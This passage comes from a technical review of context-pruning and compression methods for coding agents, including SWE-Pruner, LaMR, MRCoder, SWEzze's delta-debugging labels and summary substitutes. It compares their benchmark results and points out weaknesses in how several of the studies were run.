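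Most of Claude's saving came from shorter runs. Its average token use per round fell by only 6%, from about 17,900 to 16,800. Some of that drop would have happened without pruning, because a conversation that ends sooner has less time to grow. GLM's average token use per round fell by 17%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter runs to a cleaner context that helps the agent decide. Their prompt may also have shortened the runs. It tells the pruned agent to prefer reading whole files over searching first, and warns it that it has "only one chance, no tests, no retry". An agent that takes this warning literally will skip checks that would otherwise lengthen its run. At least part of the prompt must be specific to the pruned agent, since it mentions the pruner. A fair test of pruning would give both agents the same advice about testing.

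The effect of pruning varied widely between two Django bugs in the study. In the foreign-key run described earlier, the agent with pruning took 48 steps instead of 42, but its longest prompt was 30% shorter and its total token use was 6% lower. On the other bug, where the baseline agent had hit its limits after 164 steps, the agent with pruning finished in 56 steps and used 83% fewer tokens.

The researchers also compared SWE-Pruner with other methods on 50 randomly chosen issues, where one issue is worth two percentage points.

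| Method | Resolve rate | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 62% | 52.3 | 972,000 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 54% | 42.1 | 856,000 |
| Retrieval of similar functions | 50% | 40.2 | 771,000 |
| Summaries by a language model | 56% | 41.3 | 794,000 |
| LongCodeZip | 54% | 44.3 | 889,000 |
| SWE-Pruner | 64% | 41.1 | 670,000 |

SWE-Pruner used the fewest tokens and resolved one more issue than the agent without pruning, while the other four methods resolved three to six fewer. All five reduced the number of rounds by a similar amount, even the four that resolved fewer issues, so fewer rounds are not good evidence that an agent understands the code better. If all five used the same modified prompt, that would explain the similar reductions.

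### Question answering and code completion

Wang and colleagues report that pruning saved 29–54% of tokens on SWE-QA, but only the GLM results fit that range. Claude saved 9%, 20% and 20% on the three repositories. With pruning, GLM needed 29–41% more rounds because it opened more files before answering, but it still used fewer tokens overall. Answer quality changed by at most 0.23 points on a ten-point scale.

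In two other tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had to respond in one pass, answering multiple-choice questions from Long Code QA in one and completing Python code in the other. The target compression ratio was 4, but SWE-Pruner often removed far more because it keeps only the lines that score above its threshold.

| Context | Questions correct | Compression ratio | Completions matching exactly | Compression ratio |
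|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 54.05% | 1 | 40.5% | 1 |
| None | 38.39% | – | 13.5% | – |
| LLMLingua-2 | 55.36% | 3.57 | 15.5% | 3.32 |
| Retrieval of similar functions | 58.04% | 3.06 | 30.5% | 3.29 |
| LongCodeZip | 52.25% | 3.98 | 28.0% | 2.77 |
| SWE-Pruner | 59.46% | 13.95 | 31.5% | 5.56 |

On question answering, SWE-Pruner raised accuracy by 5.4 points while removing about 93% of the code. The percentages fit a set of about 111 questions, so the gain would be six more correct answers. Retrieving similar functions was almost as accurate, so SWE-Pruner's main advantage was using less than a quarter as much text.

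Every pruning method lowered the rate of exact matches in code completion, and even the best, SWE-Pruner, lowered it by nine points. Completing code often depends on an exact name or a local convention, and it is hard to predict when pruning which one the next line will need. This should be a concern for agents too, since they have to write code as well as answer questions about it.

### Relevance and dependency in LaMR

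Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning*, argue that a single relevance score mixes up two reasons for keeping a line. A line may answer the agent's question, or another line may depend on it. Their pruner, LaMR, scores these separately. In the session example above, `import time` is irrelevant to the question, but the expiry check uses it. The import is worth keeping only if the check stays, and a fixed score for each line can't represent that dependency.

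LaMR uses the same 0.6-billion-parameter base model as SWE-Pruner and the same training questions. To get labels for dependency, the researchers started from the lines already marked for keeping and used a parser to find what those lines rely on, including imports, definitions, the headers of enclosing functions and the matching halves of structures such as `try` and `except`. Each criterion has its own conditional random field, because lines that answer a question tend to come in blocks and supporting lines tend to be scattered. A small network then sets the weight of each criterion for every token:

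$$e_t = g_{t,\text{sem}}\, e_{t,\text{sem}} + g_{t,\text{dep}}\, e_{t,\text{dep}}$$

The two weights *g* add up to one. A final random field uses the combined scores to label each token keep or remove, and LaMR keeps a line if at least 40% of it is marked for keeping. A repair step then restores missing headers, brackets, imports and some return lines. In the session example, this step could restore both lines the agent might miss.

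The table shows the change in total token use compared with no pruning.

| Task | Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Pruner | Sonnet 4.5, LaMR | Opus 4.6, SWE-Pruner | Opus 4.6, LaMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −23.1% | −30.5% | +6.6% | −3.0% |
| SWE-QA, Streamlink | −6.7% | −25.7% | +1.1% | −10.4% |
| SWE-QA, Reflex | −17.8% | −31.3% | +8.9% | −2.2% |
| SWE-QA, Conan | −18.0% | −20.5% | +21.9% | +7.9% |

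The Opus results may matter most for current agents. With this stronger model, SWE-Pruner increased token use on every task, and LaMR saved only 3% of tokens on SWE-bench Verified. Pruning hardly changed how many issues either model resolved. Opus resolved 378 without pruning, 383 with SWE-Pruner and 380 with LaMR, while Sonnet resolved 353, 360 and 359, respectively.

Wang and colleagues suggest that SWE-Pruner removes structural lines that a strong model needs, so the model rereads files. This fits the SWE-QA runs, where Opus took more rounds with SWE-Pruner. It fits SWE-bench less well, because rounds fell from 30.9 to 26.8 while tokens per round rose from about 15,100 to 18,600. LaMR's runs also used more tokens per round than unpruned runs, at about 17,600. An unpruned Opus agent may already read selectively, so the advice in SWE-Pruner's prompt to read whole files could add more text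 than the pruner removes. This assumes that the LaMR study kept that prompt, which seems likely because it adopted the same evaluation protocol.

On the one-pass tests, LaMR scored 61.26% on Long Code QA at a compression ratio of 16.5, about two questions better than SWE-Pruner. It raised exact matches in completion from 31.5% to 35.5%, five points below the score with full code, while compressing less than SWE-Pruner. Its completion score depends on which functions it starts from. At the 8× compression target, LaMR got its best score, 34.5%, when LongCodeZip ranked the functions before LaMR pruned their lines. With ordinary retrieval, LaMR scored 31.0%, the same as SWE-Pruner at that target. When SWE-Pruner was given the functions that LongCodeZip had ranked, it scored only 13.0%. LaMR was clearly better in that direct comparison, but SWE-Pruner's score was slightly below the 13.5% that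 the model achieved with no context, so the set-up may not have suited SWE-Pruner.

The comparison with SWE-Pruner has another weakness. The researchers say they reran SWE-Pruner in their own set-up, but its Sonnet results on SWE-bench and its one-pass scores are identical to those in the original study. They were probably copied. If so, the differences between the two methods partly reflect the different set-ups. A more direct test, on the Conan repository, examined LaMR's own parts. Without parser-based structure, the average answer score fell from 8.48 to 8.37 and Sonnet took 21.3 rounds instead of 18.8, although it used about 8% fewer tokens.

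### Selecting context from a first draft with MRCoder

The pruners above judge relevance before any new code exists. *MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) has a small model write rough drafts first, then uses the drafts to decide which retrieved code to keep. The method is for writing a single function in an existing repository, and the researchers did not test it with agents.

MRCoder divides the retrieved functions and classes into groups of four, and the small model writes one draft from each group. MRCoder keeps a piece of code if it defines or calls a function that its group's draft also calls, and it also keeps the piece most similar to the draft. A larger model then writes the final function from the remaining code. The larger model can also check several tokens of a draft at once and accept those that match its own choices, which saves time without changing the result.

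In one example, the task was to write a function called `minor_third` in a music library. A search returned code with similar names, such as `minor_triad`. When the prompt included all of this code, the model called the wrong function. The small model's draft called `get_interval`, so MRCoder kept that function's definition, and the larger model then wrote the correct call.

The table shows the percentage of 230 CoderEval tasks that models solved on the first attempt, depending on how many pieces of code the search returned.

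| Model and method | 3 pieces | 5 pieces | 7 pieces | 10 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, all retrieved code | 31.7 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, LongCodeZip | 36.5 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, MRCoder | 37.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, all retrieved code | 31.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LongCodeZip | 26.5 | 30.0 | 26.9 | 27.8 |
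| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, MRCoder | 31.7 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 36.5 |

With all the retrieved code in the prompt, DeepSeek-Coder solved about 17 fewer tasks with ten retrieved pieces than with three. This is further evidence that surplus code can hurt small models answering in one pass. MRCoder prevented that decline, and with ten pieces it scored 12.6 points higher than unfiltered retrieval, which is the 52.7% relative improvement that the researchers highlight.

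The results were less consistent on DevEval, a larger benchmark with 1,462 usable tasks. MRCoder raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 15.3% to 18.1% with ten pieces of code, but with DeepSeek-Coder it reached 26.3%, below LongCodeZip's 27.6%. MRCoder also removes less text than LongCodeZip. For Qwen2.5-Coder on CoderEval with ten pieces, MRCoder cut the context from 7,300 tokens to 3,600, while LongCodeZip cut it to 2,900. Across both benchmarks, MRCoder used roughly 30–50% fewer tokens than unfiltered retrieval.

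The rule for matching function calls was important on DevEval. Removing it lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score with three pieces of code from 19.9% to 14.8%, below the 15.8% the model scored with unfiltered retrieval. On CoderEval the rule made much less difference, and DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better without it in two of the four settings. A likely weakness is that if the small model calls the wrong function in its draft, MRCoder will keep code that supports the mistake.

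## Training a compressor on the smallest context that still yields a fix

The pruners described so far select code that seems related to a task, but related code is not always enough to fix a bug. SWE-Pruner's training labels, for example, came from the lines a model cited when it answered questions about code. Jia and colleagues used a stricter criterion, which is whether a model can still fix the bug using only the code that was kept. Their method, Oracle-guided Code Distillation, removes parts of the retrieved code, has a model write patches from the rest, and runs the project's tests on those patches. It repeats this until it can remove nothing more without losing the fix. This search is too slow to run on every new issue, so they used its results to train SWEzze, a small model that predicts which code the search would have kept.

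### What makes a context sufficient and minimal

The search starts with an issue description, a fault location (the place that probably needs editing) and the retrieved code $C$. A subset $\hat{C}$ of that code is sufficient if a model that receives it, along with the description and the location, can write a patch that passes the tests. It is minimal if removing any single piece makes it insufficient. With $S(X) = 1$ for a sufficient set of code and $S(X) = 0$ for an insufficient one, a minimal sufficient context satisfies

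$$S(\hat{C}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad S(\hat{C} \setminus \{e\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every piece } e \text{ in } \hat{C}$$

A context can meet this definition without being the smallest one that works. Finding the smallest would mean trying every subset, and 50 pieces of code have about $10^{15}$ subsets. *WDD* (2024), a paper on shrinking test inputs, notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so it has no known efficient solution. Checking whether any single piece can be removed takes only one trial per remaining piece.

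The weaker standard can leave a lot of surplus. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an eight-line program that crashes at its last line, `crash(c)`. The program sets `c = 3` and then recalculates *c* from other variables. The standard algorithm removes only the line `c = 3`. It then needs all seven remaining lines, because *c* now gets its value only from the other variables. Keeping just `c = 3` and the last line should cause the same crash. Retrieved code can contain similar alternatives. Jia and colleagues point out that either of two helper functions may allow a correct patch, so one bug can have several minimal sufficient contexts.

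*SkillReducer* (2026), which applies the same technique to descriptions of agents' skills, gives the stronger guarantee that no smaller part of the result would work. This guarantee holds only if adding material never turns a success into a failure. Retrieved code often fails this condition, since distractors are one of the main reasons for condensing it. A minimal sufficient context could therefore contain a misleading function and a second function that corrects the false impression. Removing either function alone might ruin the fix, even though removing both would not.

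### Finding a subset that works

The program splits each file into functions and each function into blocks of consecutive statements. It removes only whole units, so it never leaves half a condition behind. It then gives each unit *u* a priority:

$$\Phi(u) = w_p\, \mathbb{I}(u \in F_{\text{patch}}) + w_c \log(1 + |L_{\text{cov}}(u)|) + w_s\, \text{Sym}(u, P)$$

The first term adds to the score only if the developers' patch changes the file that contains the unit. $L_{\text{cov}}(u)$ is the set of lines in the unit that the failing tests execute, and Sym measures how many variable, function and class names the unit shares with the developers' patch *P*. The weights *w* are adjustable. The logarithm stops code that runs in almost every test from dominating the score. Before weighting, 7 executed lines add 2.1 and 99 add only 4.6.

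These scores rely on the correct patch, which is available for training bugs but not for new ones. They guide the search, while the tests determine whether a subset works. The scores still affect the result, because when a bug has several minimal contexts, the search tends to find the one that most resembles the developers' fix.

Removing code step by step requires starting with a context that yields a fix, and the full retrieved code may not yield one. A genetic search therefore looks for a subset that does. Each candidate is a string of ones and zeros that records which files and functions it includes. Some of the first candidates contain only files that the developers changed. The rest are chosen at random, with high-priority code more likely to be included. The best fifth of each generation survives, and new candidates combine whole files from two parents, with some random changes. Among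 failed candidates, those with the highest total priority rank first, which favours larger contexts. The search stops at the first candidate that yields a fix.

A model may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, so the program generates several patches per candidate and accepts the candidate if at least half of them pass. The released code, *Artifact for Paper* (2026), generates five patches by default, so at least three must pass.

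When Jia and colleagues left out the genetic search, the number of bugs with a minimised context fell by 52.7%. So for about half of the bugs in the final data, the full retrieved code apparently failed the vote but some part of it passed. Some of these passes are probably luck, because the genetic search tests many candidate contexts, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that surplus code prevents fixes. If each patch for a bug had a 30% chance of passing, whatever code was in the prompt, one candidate would pass the vote 16% of the time, but at least one of ten would pass 83% of the time.

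### Delta debugging with eight segments

The second phase shrinks the working subset by delta debugging, a technique from software testing. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used it to find out which part of an input makes a program crash. For a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser during printing, 57 trials reduced 896 lines of HTML to one. Jia and colleagues look for the code that makes a patch pass, but the algorithm, called ddmin, is essentially the same:

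1. Divide the segments into two groups and try each group alone. If one works, discard everything else and start again with that group.
2. If no group works alone, try leaving out one group at a time. If the rest works, discard the omitted group and continue with the others.
3. If that fails too, divide the segments into twice as many groups and return to trying each one alone. Stop when every group is a single segment and none can go.

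Suppose there are eight segments and a fix needs the third and the sixth. The program saves earlier results, so the table lists only new trials.

| Trial | Segments in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 2 3 4; then 5 6 7 8 | Both fail, so divide into four groups |
| 3–6 | 1 2; 3 4; 5 6; 7 8 | All fail, so leave out one group at a time |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | Works, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | Fails |
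| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | Works, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All fail |
| 14 | 4 5 6 | Fails |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | Works, so discard 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | Works, so discard 5 |

The search ends here because segments 3 and 6 have each already failed alone. It took 16 trials, while testing every subset of the eight segments would take 256. The worst case for *n* segments is $n^2 + 3n$ trials, or 88 for eight. With five patches per trial, even 16 trials require 80 patches and 80 test runs.

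Jia and colleagues reduce the number of trials by sorting the segments from lowest to highest priority before dividing them. If the scores are good, the needed segments end up next to each other at the end of the list. For example, if segments 7 and 8 are the needed ones, the algorithm finds on the second trial that segments 5–8 are enough, and on the fourth that 7 and 8 are enough. Two more trials confirm that both are needed, for a total of six.

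The program runs ddmin on whole files first, then on the functions in the remaining files, and finally on blocks within the remaining functions. This order, known as hierarchical delta debugging, can remove a file with dozens of functions in one trial. According to *WDD*, methods of this kind typically repeat all the levels until they can remove nothing more. Jia and colleagues' published algorithm runs each level once, so it could keep a function that became unnecessary only after later cuts.

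An unlucky vote can also put errors into the results. If removing a needed segment cuts a patch's pass rate from 90% to 30%, the shortened context still wins the vote 16% of the time. The search never restores a discarded segment.

### Which code the search kept

Jia and colleagues sampled 10,000 issues from SWE-Smith, a collection of about 50,000, and retrieved code for them with Agentless. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the patches. The search found a sufficient context for 3,157 bugs in 41 Python repositories.

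The relevance density, which is the share of segments that survive the search, was 8.4% overall and below 2% in the largest contexts. Much of this decline is arithmetic. If a fix needs four segments regardless of how many the retriever returns, the density is 20% in a context of 20 segments and 2% in a context of 200. The decline therefore doesn't show that the extra code does harm.

The search kept some kinds of code much more often than others.

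| Kind of segment | Share that the search kept |
|---|---|
| Data classes and type definitions | 39.2% |
| Other definitions | 11.7% |
| Code in the call chain | 10.2% |
| General utilities | 7.2% |

The high figure for data classes and type definitions makes sense, because a patch has to use the right field names and types. Jia and colleagues attribute it to the many bugs that involve mismatched types or wrong field names. General utilities, which they describe as the strongest source of noise, were kept at a rate only slightly below the 8.4% average, so removing all of them would discard needed code. The search kept 7.5% of methods (functions that belong to a class), but methods made up 78% of all segments, so they still account for about 70% of the needed code. Most of a compressor's work is therefore deciding which methods to keep.

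The sample also leaves out the 6,843 issues for which the search found no context that yielded a fix. Some of those bugs were presumably too hard for the model, and others may have needed code that Agentless did not retrieve. Harder bugs may well need more context, so the 8.4% probably applies best to fairly easy ones.

### How SWEzze learns from the search

SWEzze is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters that rates how well a text matches a query. SWEzze's query is the issue description and the fault location, and it scores one code segment at a time from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that the search would have kept the segment.

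With so few positive labels, a model could be right 91.6% of the time by always answering "discard". Jia and colleagues counter this by increasing the penalty for losing a needed segment in proportion to the imbalance. They give no formula, but with the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the penalty for one segment would be

$$\ell = -w_r \big[ w_+\, y \log f + (1 - y) \log(1 - f) \big]$$

where *f* is SWEzze's score, *y* is 1 if the search kept the segment and 0 if not, and $w_+$ is the extra weight for needed segments. The data contain about 11 discarded segments for every kept one, so $w_+$ would be about 11. A score of 0.1 for a needed segment would then cost as much as a score of 0.9 for eleven unneeded ones. The weight $w_r$ depends on the kind of segment and makes rare but useful kinds, such as type definitions, count for more.

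Given a new issue, SWEzze scores every segment and adds the best ones to the prompt, up to a token budget. In the main tests, the budget was a fifth of the retrieved code. The selected code usually came in slightly under budget because SWEzze stops when no remaining segment fits or scores high enough.

Scoring segments separately is fast, but it doesn't account for how they work together. If either of two helper functions would be enough, the search keeps one and labels the other unnecessary, so SWEzze trains on opposite labels for nearly equivalent code. On a new issue, it may keep both such functions or neither.

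### The Matplotlib resolution bug

One of the test issues is the Matplotlib bug mentioned earlier, in which the library miscalculates a figure's DPI (dots per inch) on macOS. The developers' fix reads a saved value called `_original_dpi`.

Delta debugging found a minimal sufficient context that doesn't contain this value. It includes a line from a `resize` method that divides the figure's DPI by the screen's pixel ratio. From this line, a model could infer how the two quantities relate and recalculate the DPI. That fix differed from the developers' but also passed the tests. SWEzze kept this part of the method. LongCodeZip kept irrelevant code instead, and SWE-Pruner kept only one line of the function. With either of their contexts, the model wrote a patch that failed.

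The example shows why Jia and colleagues use tests to define the labels. A method that kept only the code behind the developers' own fix would have discarded a context that was enough for a different fix. But the researchers chose the example to show SWEzze at its best, and measuring how often it helps requires the full benchmark.

### Results with three models

Jia and colleagues tested SWEzze against three other compressors, LLMLingua-2, LongCodeZip and SWE-Pruner, in the Agentless pipeline on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The supporting context was the ten related pieces of code that Agentless ranked highest, which averaged about 15,700 tokens for GPT-5.2, 15,900 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7,800 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The table shows how many issues each model resolved, with the compression ratio in brackets.

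| Supporting context | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retrieved code | 266 | 239 | 200 |
| None | 262 | 231 | 193 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 272 (2.94) | 245 (2.98) | 193 (2.80) |
| LongCodeZip | 284 (7.67) | 238 (5.02) | 199 (7.40) |
| SWE-Pruner | 270 (22.37) | 233 (4.10) | 192 (49.75) |
| SWEzze | 289 (6.55) | 261 (6.03) | 210 (5.95) |

Compared with the full retrieved code, SWEzze raised the resolve rate from 53.2% to 57.8% for GPT-5.2, from 47.8% to 52.2% for DeepSeek and from 40.0% to 42.0% for Qwen. These are gains of 4.6, 4.4 and 2.0 percentage points, which the study's summary reports as relative improvements of 5.0% to 9.2%.

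SWEzze's gains of 23 and 22 issues for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek are probably real, but its gain of ten for Qwen and its lead of five over LongCodeZip for GPT-5.2 could be chance, because results vary between identical runs. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) found that two identical runs disagreed on 6 of 70 issues, about 9%. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which tested context selection on newer issues, found that generating a second patch from the same prompt changed 8.7–18.9% of outcomes. If 9% of 500 outcomes change at random, two totals will typically differ by about seven issues; if 18.9% change, they will differ by about ten.

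With DeepSeek, SWEzze resolved 99.2% of the issues that any method in the comparison resolved, so the other methods together resolved only about two that it missed. That overlap is surprisingly high if repeated runs vary as much as they did in the other two studies. Jia and colleagues released the patches for every model and method, so other researchers can check the overlap.

The compressors also removed very different amounts of text. SWE-Pruner cut Qwen's context to about 160 tokens on average, and Qwen resolved almost the same number of issues as it did with no context. SWE-Pruner normally receives a specific question with each read, which this pipeline can't supply. LLMLingua-2 left about twice as much text as SWEzze. Jia and colleagues used default or recommended settings for these two methods, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform at SWEzze's budget.

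LLMLingua-2 damages most of the code it shortens, yet GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each resolved six more issues with its output than with the full code. This is probably because the compressors here shortened supporting code and left the lines to be edited intact. When Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues used LLMLingua-2 to shorten the files to be edited as well, GPT-5.6 resolved 30.0% of issues, compared with 43.7% when given a few whole files.

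The next table gives the average number of tokens per issue, including the model's output, and the seconds each compressor took.

| Supporting context | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retrieved code | 17,408 | 23,194 | 13,901 |
| None | 2,767 | 7,627 | 4,394 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 7,731 (0.9 s) | 12,864 (0.9 s) | 7,236 (0.4 s) |
| LongCodeZip | 4,667 (27.8 s) | 10,569 (34.6 s) | 6,028 (10.9 s) |
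| SWE-Pruner | 3,393 (1.1 s) | 11,214 (1.2 s) | 4,822 (0.5 s) |
| SWEzze | 4,992 (5.9 s) | 10,230 (10.0 s) | 6,707 (2.5 s) |

SWEzze reduced total token use by 71.3% for GPT-5.2, 55.9% for DeepSeek and 51.8% for Qwen. These reductions are far larger than any plausible random variation and are more certain than the gains in resolved issues. For GPT-5.2, LongCodeZip saved slightly more tokens and resolved nearly as many issues, but took almost five times as long.

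### Full context against none

The study's most revealing comparison is between giving models all the retrieved code and giving them none. GPT-5.2 resolved 266 issues (53.2%) with the code and 262 (52.4%) without it. DeepSeek resolved eight more with the code, and Qwen seven more. All three models did better with the code, but even their combined difference of 19 issues out of 1,500 could easily be due to chance.

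The "no context" prompts in this test still gave the model the fault location, because Agentless had already searched the repository. They averaged about 1,700 to 6,400 tokens, which suggests that they also included the code to be edited. On 300 issues from 2025 and 2026, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resolved 8.7% and Claude Opus 5 resolved 13.0% when given only the issue text. When the prompt contained the files that the true fix changes, the rates were 49.3% and 46.3%. Retrieval is therefore essential for finding the code to edit, but the other code around it added little in Jia and colleagues' test.

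However, SWEzze can only select from the same retrieved code, and GPT-5.2 resolved 27 more issues with its selection than with no supporting context. The simplest explanation is that the retrieved code contained useful pieces and the rest cancelled most of their benefit. Taken at face value, the figures for GPT-5.2 mean that the selected code added 27 fixes and the surplus removed 23. DeepSeek's figures are similar (30 and 22), and Qwen's are smaller (17 and 10). This is some of the best evidence that surplus code harms a model answering in one pass, because the issues, the model and the pool of retrieved code stay the same.

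The difference in token use is even greater. For GPT-5.2, adding all the supporting code used 14,641 more tokens per issue than adding none, or about 1.8 million tokens for each of the four extra fixes. SWEzze's selection used 2,225 more tokens per issue than adding none, or about 41,000 for each of the 27 extra fixes. The 1.8 million figure is very rough because it rests on a gap of only four issues, but a pipeline that passes on its raw search results clearly uses many more tokens for few extra fixes.

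Other evidence suggests that the effect of extra context varies. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) reports that additional context made repair worse in 61 of 177 comparisons, and improved it or made no difference in the other 116. In one issue from SymPy, a mathematics library, including more files led the model to edit an unrelated file. In Sam-Bodden's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 25 of 70 issues when it saw little besides the code to be edited and 19 when it saw whole files, although the shorter context also showed the model where to edit.

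The gap between full context and none might be larger on less familiar projects. The projects in SWE-bench Verified are well known, and GPT-5.2 may have learned many of their internal interfaces in training. It could then write a correct Django call without seeing the definition. Models have no such knowledge of a company's private code, so discarding the wrong part of the supporting context should do more harm there.

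### Limits of the method

All the training and test projects are in Python. The hierarchy of files, functions and blocks would work in most other languages, but what the compressor learned to keep might not carry over. For example, the share of type definitions that are needed could be very different in a language that requires explicit types everywhere.

Jia and colleagues also tested SWEzze only in a fixed pipeline, with a fault location that Agentless had already found. An agent often starts without one. It can also reopen a file if the compressor has removed too much, which might reduce both the harm and the benefit of compression. The average delay of about six seconds is tolerable once per issue, but it matters more in an agent, which may read code dozens of times in a run (though its observations are usually shorter than these contexts).

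The labels depend on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which wrote the patches during the search. Jia and colleagues argue that the labels transfer well to other models, because SWEzze helped three models that were not used in the search. Of these, Qwen3-Coder-Next gained the least, though it is the most closely related to Qwen3-Coder-30B, so there is no sign that SWEzze works best for similar models. Qwen3-Coder-Next also started with only half as much retrieved code, which left less surplus to remove.

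It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the search. SWEzze and SWE-Pruner both build on a 0.6-billion-parameter reranker, but they differ in their labels, the size of the pieces they remove and how they set the budget. Jia and colleagues report no test of the same reranker without the training, or with labels that are easier to produce, such as the code that the failing tests execute. If either version did nearly as well, the effort of the search would be hard to justify. If neither did, developers could produce more labels from their own projects, since the search needs only past issues with their patches and tests.

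## Replacing code with summaries, signatures, pointers or learned vectors

SWE-Pruner and SWEzze select lines of code, so everything they pass on comes unchanged from the project. A compressor can also replace the code with something shorter, such as a summary, a list of function signatures, a pointer to the right lines, or vectors that a model has learned to read. A replacement can cover a whole file in a few lines. But agents often need the exact text, to see what the code does in unusual cases and to quote it in an edit. In the SWE-Pruner study, an agent that received summaries resolved slightly fewer issues than one that read the original code.

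### Questions that summaries could not answer

Sam-Bodden tested substitutes for code directly. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered three questions about each of 15 classes from three Python projects, working from one of four versions of the class. The questions were drawn from each project's own tests, and GPT-4o mini, a model from another developer, graded the answers.

| Version of the class | Average tokens | Correct answers |
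|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1,124 | 27 of 45 |
| Summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 165 | 4 of 45 |
| Summary by a 3-billion-parameter model | 180 | 4 of 45 |
| Signatures and docstrings | 212 | 6 of 45 |

No summary led to a correct answer where the source code had failed. The frontier model's summaries did no better than the small model's, so the problem was probably lost detail rather than poor writing. Suppose a test checks that a function raises an error when it receives an empty list. A summary such as "computes the average of a list" would leave out that behavior.

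The test puts summaries at a disadvantage because the models apparently wrote them without seeing the questions, within a budget of 180 tokens. A compressor inside an agent can often use the agent's current question to decide what to include, so the result applies best to general summaries written in advance. Even the full source was enough to answer only 60% of the questions, partly because some depended on code outside the class.

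Summaries of past fixes differ from summaries that replace code, because an agent can take a general direction from them and then read the actual code before editing it. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents the right summary of a past fix, resolve rates rose.

### Signatures around the code to be edited

Sam-Bodden's second test measured patches. It used all 71 issues in SWE-bench Verified whose reference fix changes more than one file, minus one whose reference fix failed its own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the files that needed changing and wrote search-and-replace edits in a single reply, with up to two retries if an edit didn't match the file. The files came in three versions:

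- complete files
- the code that the reference fix edits, with class outlines and function signatures in place of the rest
- the code that the reference fix edits, with the rest deleted

| Version of the files | Issues resolved (of 70) | Average context tokens | Tokens per resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Signatures for the rest | 23 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Rest deleted | 25 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

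Signatures did not help more than deletion, contrary to what Sam-Bodden had predicted before collecting any data. Six issues were resolved only when the rest of the code was deleted and four only when it was replaced with signatures, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.754). The difference between signatures and complete files was not significant either (p = 0.344), and the difference between deletion and complete files was borderline (p = 0.070).

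Another problem with the comparisons to complete files is that both trimmed versions keep exactly the code that the reference fix edits, which shows the model where to edit. The complete files contain the same code but don't mark it. The extra four to six fixes could therefore come from this hint, the shorter context, or chance. The comparison between signatures and deletion is fairer because both versions give the same hint.

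Signatures may have been at a disadvantage because models sometimes quoted the generated outlines as if they were text from the file, and the edit then failed to match. Models needed retries on 24 issues with signatures, 15 with deletion and 11 with complete files. Sam-Bodden also tried adding a short description of which functions call which, averaging 215 tokens. This version resolved 26 issues, compared with 23 in a repeat of the deletion run (p = 0.375). Identical runs vary enough that a difference of three issues is weak evidence that the description helped.

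Signatures thus seem to add little once a model has the code it must edit and only one reply in which to edit it. An agent could behave differently, since it might use a signature to decide what to open next. Several tools rely on signatures for that purpose:

- Aider, one of the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, gives the model a map of the repository's most relevant functions and classes, by default in about 1,000 tokens.
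- *RepoNav* (2026) presents search results as a list of files with matching line ranges and the names of a few neighbouring functions. A separate command lists everything in a file without the function bodies.
- *FastCode* (2026) has the agent judge files by their paths and signatures before it reads any code.

Prose has been less useful for helping agents find code. Gloaguen and colleagues found that overviews in context files did not help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. In an exploratory test by Sam-Bodden, searching a repository through a hierarchy of summaries worked no better than ordinary retrieval.

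### Paritok-4B: mostly copying

*Paritok-4B* (Shi and Chen, 2026) describes a compressor that combines selection with some substitution. A program between the agent and the main model splits each request into segments, such as one file read or one command's output. A model with 4 billion parameters receives each segment with a statement of what the agent is trying to do. It returns a shorter version, or nothing if the segment seems useless. The model is supposed to copy the code lines it keeps and may replace a removed function body with a marker such as `[body: 40 lines]`. It rewrites the agent's earlier reasoning more freely, as one sentence of up to 200 characters.

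GPT-4.1 mini condensed 45,000 segments of real OpenHands trajectories, and Paritok-4B learned to imitate the 40,606 results that passed automatic checks. As with SWE-Pruner, the labels come from a model's judgement rather than from running tests.

Shi and Chen measured how much of the compressor's output was copied from its input. Across 300 issues, 92.2% of output lines matched the input exactly, and 96.2% of the names, paths and numbers in the output also appeared in the input. The differences can matter. In one training example, GPT-4.1 mini expanded the exception name `FailedParse` to `tatsu.exceptions.FailedParse`, a full name that the input did not contain.

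The intent had a modest effect on which lines were kept. In the file reads that GPT-4.1 mini condensed, 23.4% of the names in the kept lines also appeared in the intent, compared with 16.7% in the removed lines. The intent made little difference to how much text was kept. Shi and Chen did not check whether Paritok-4B learned this tendency from its training data.

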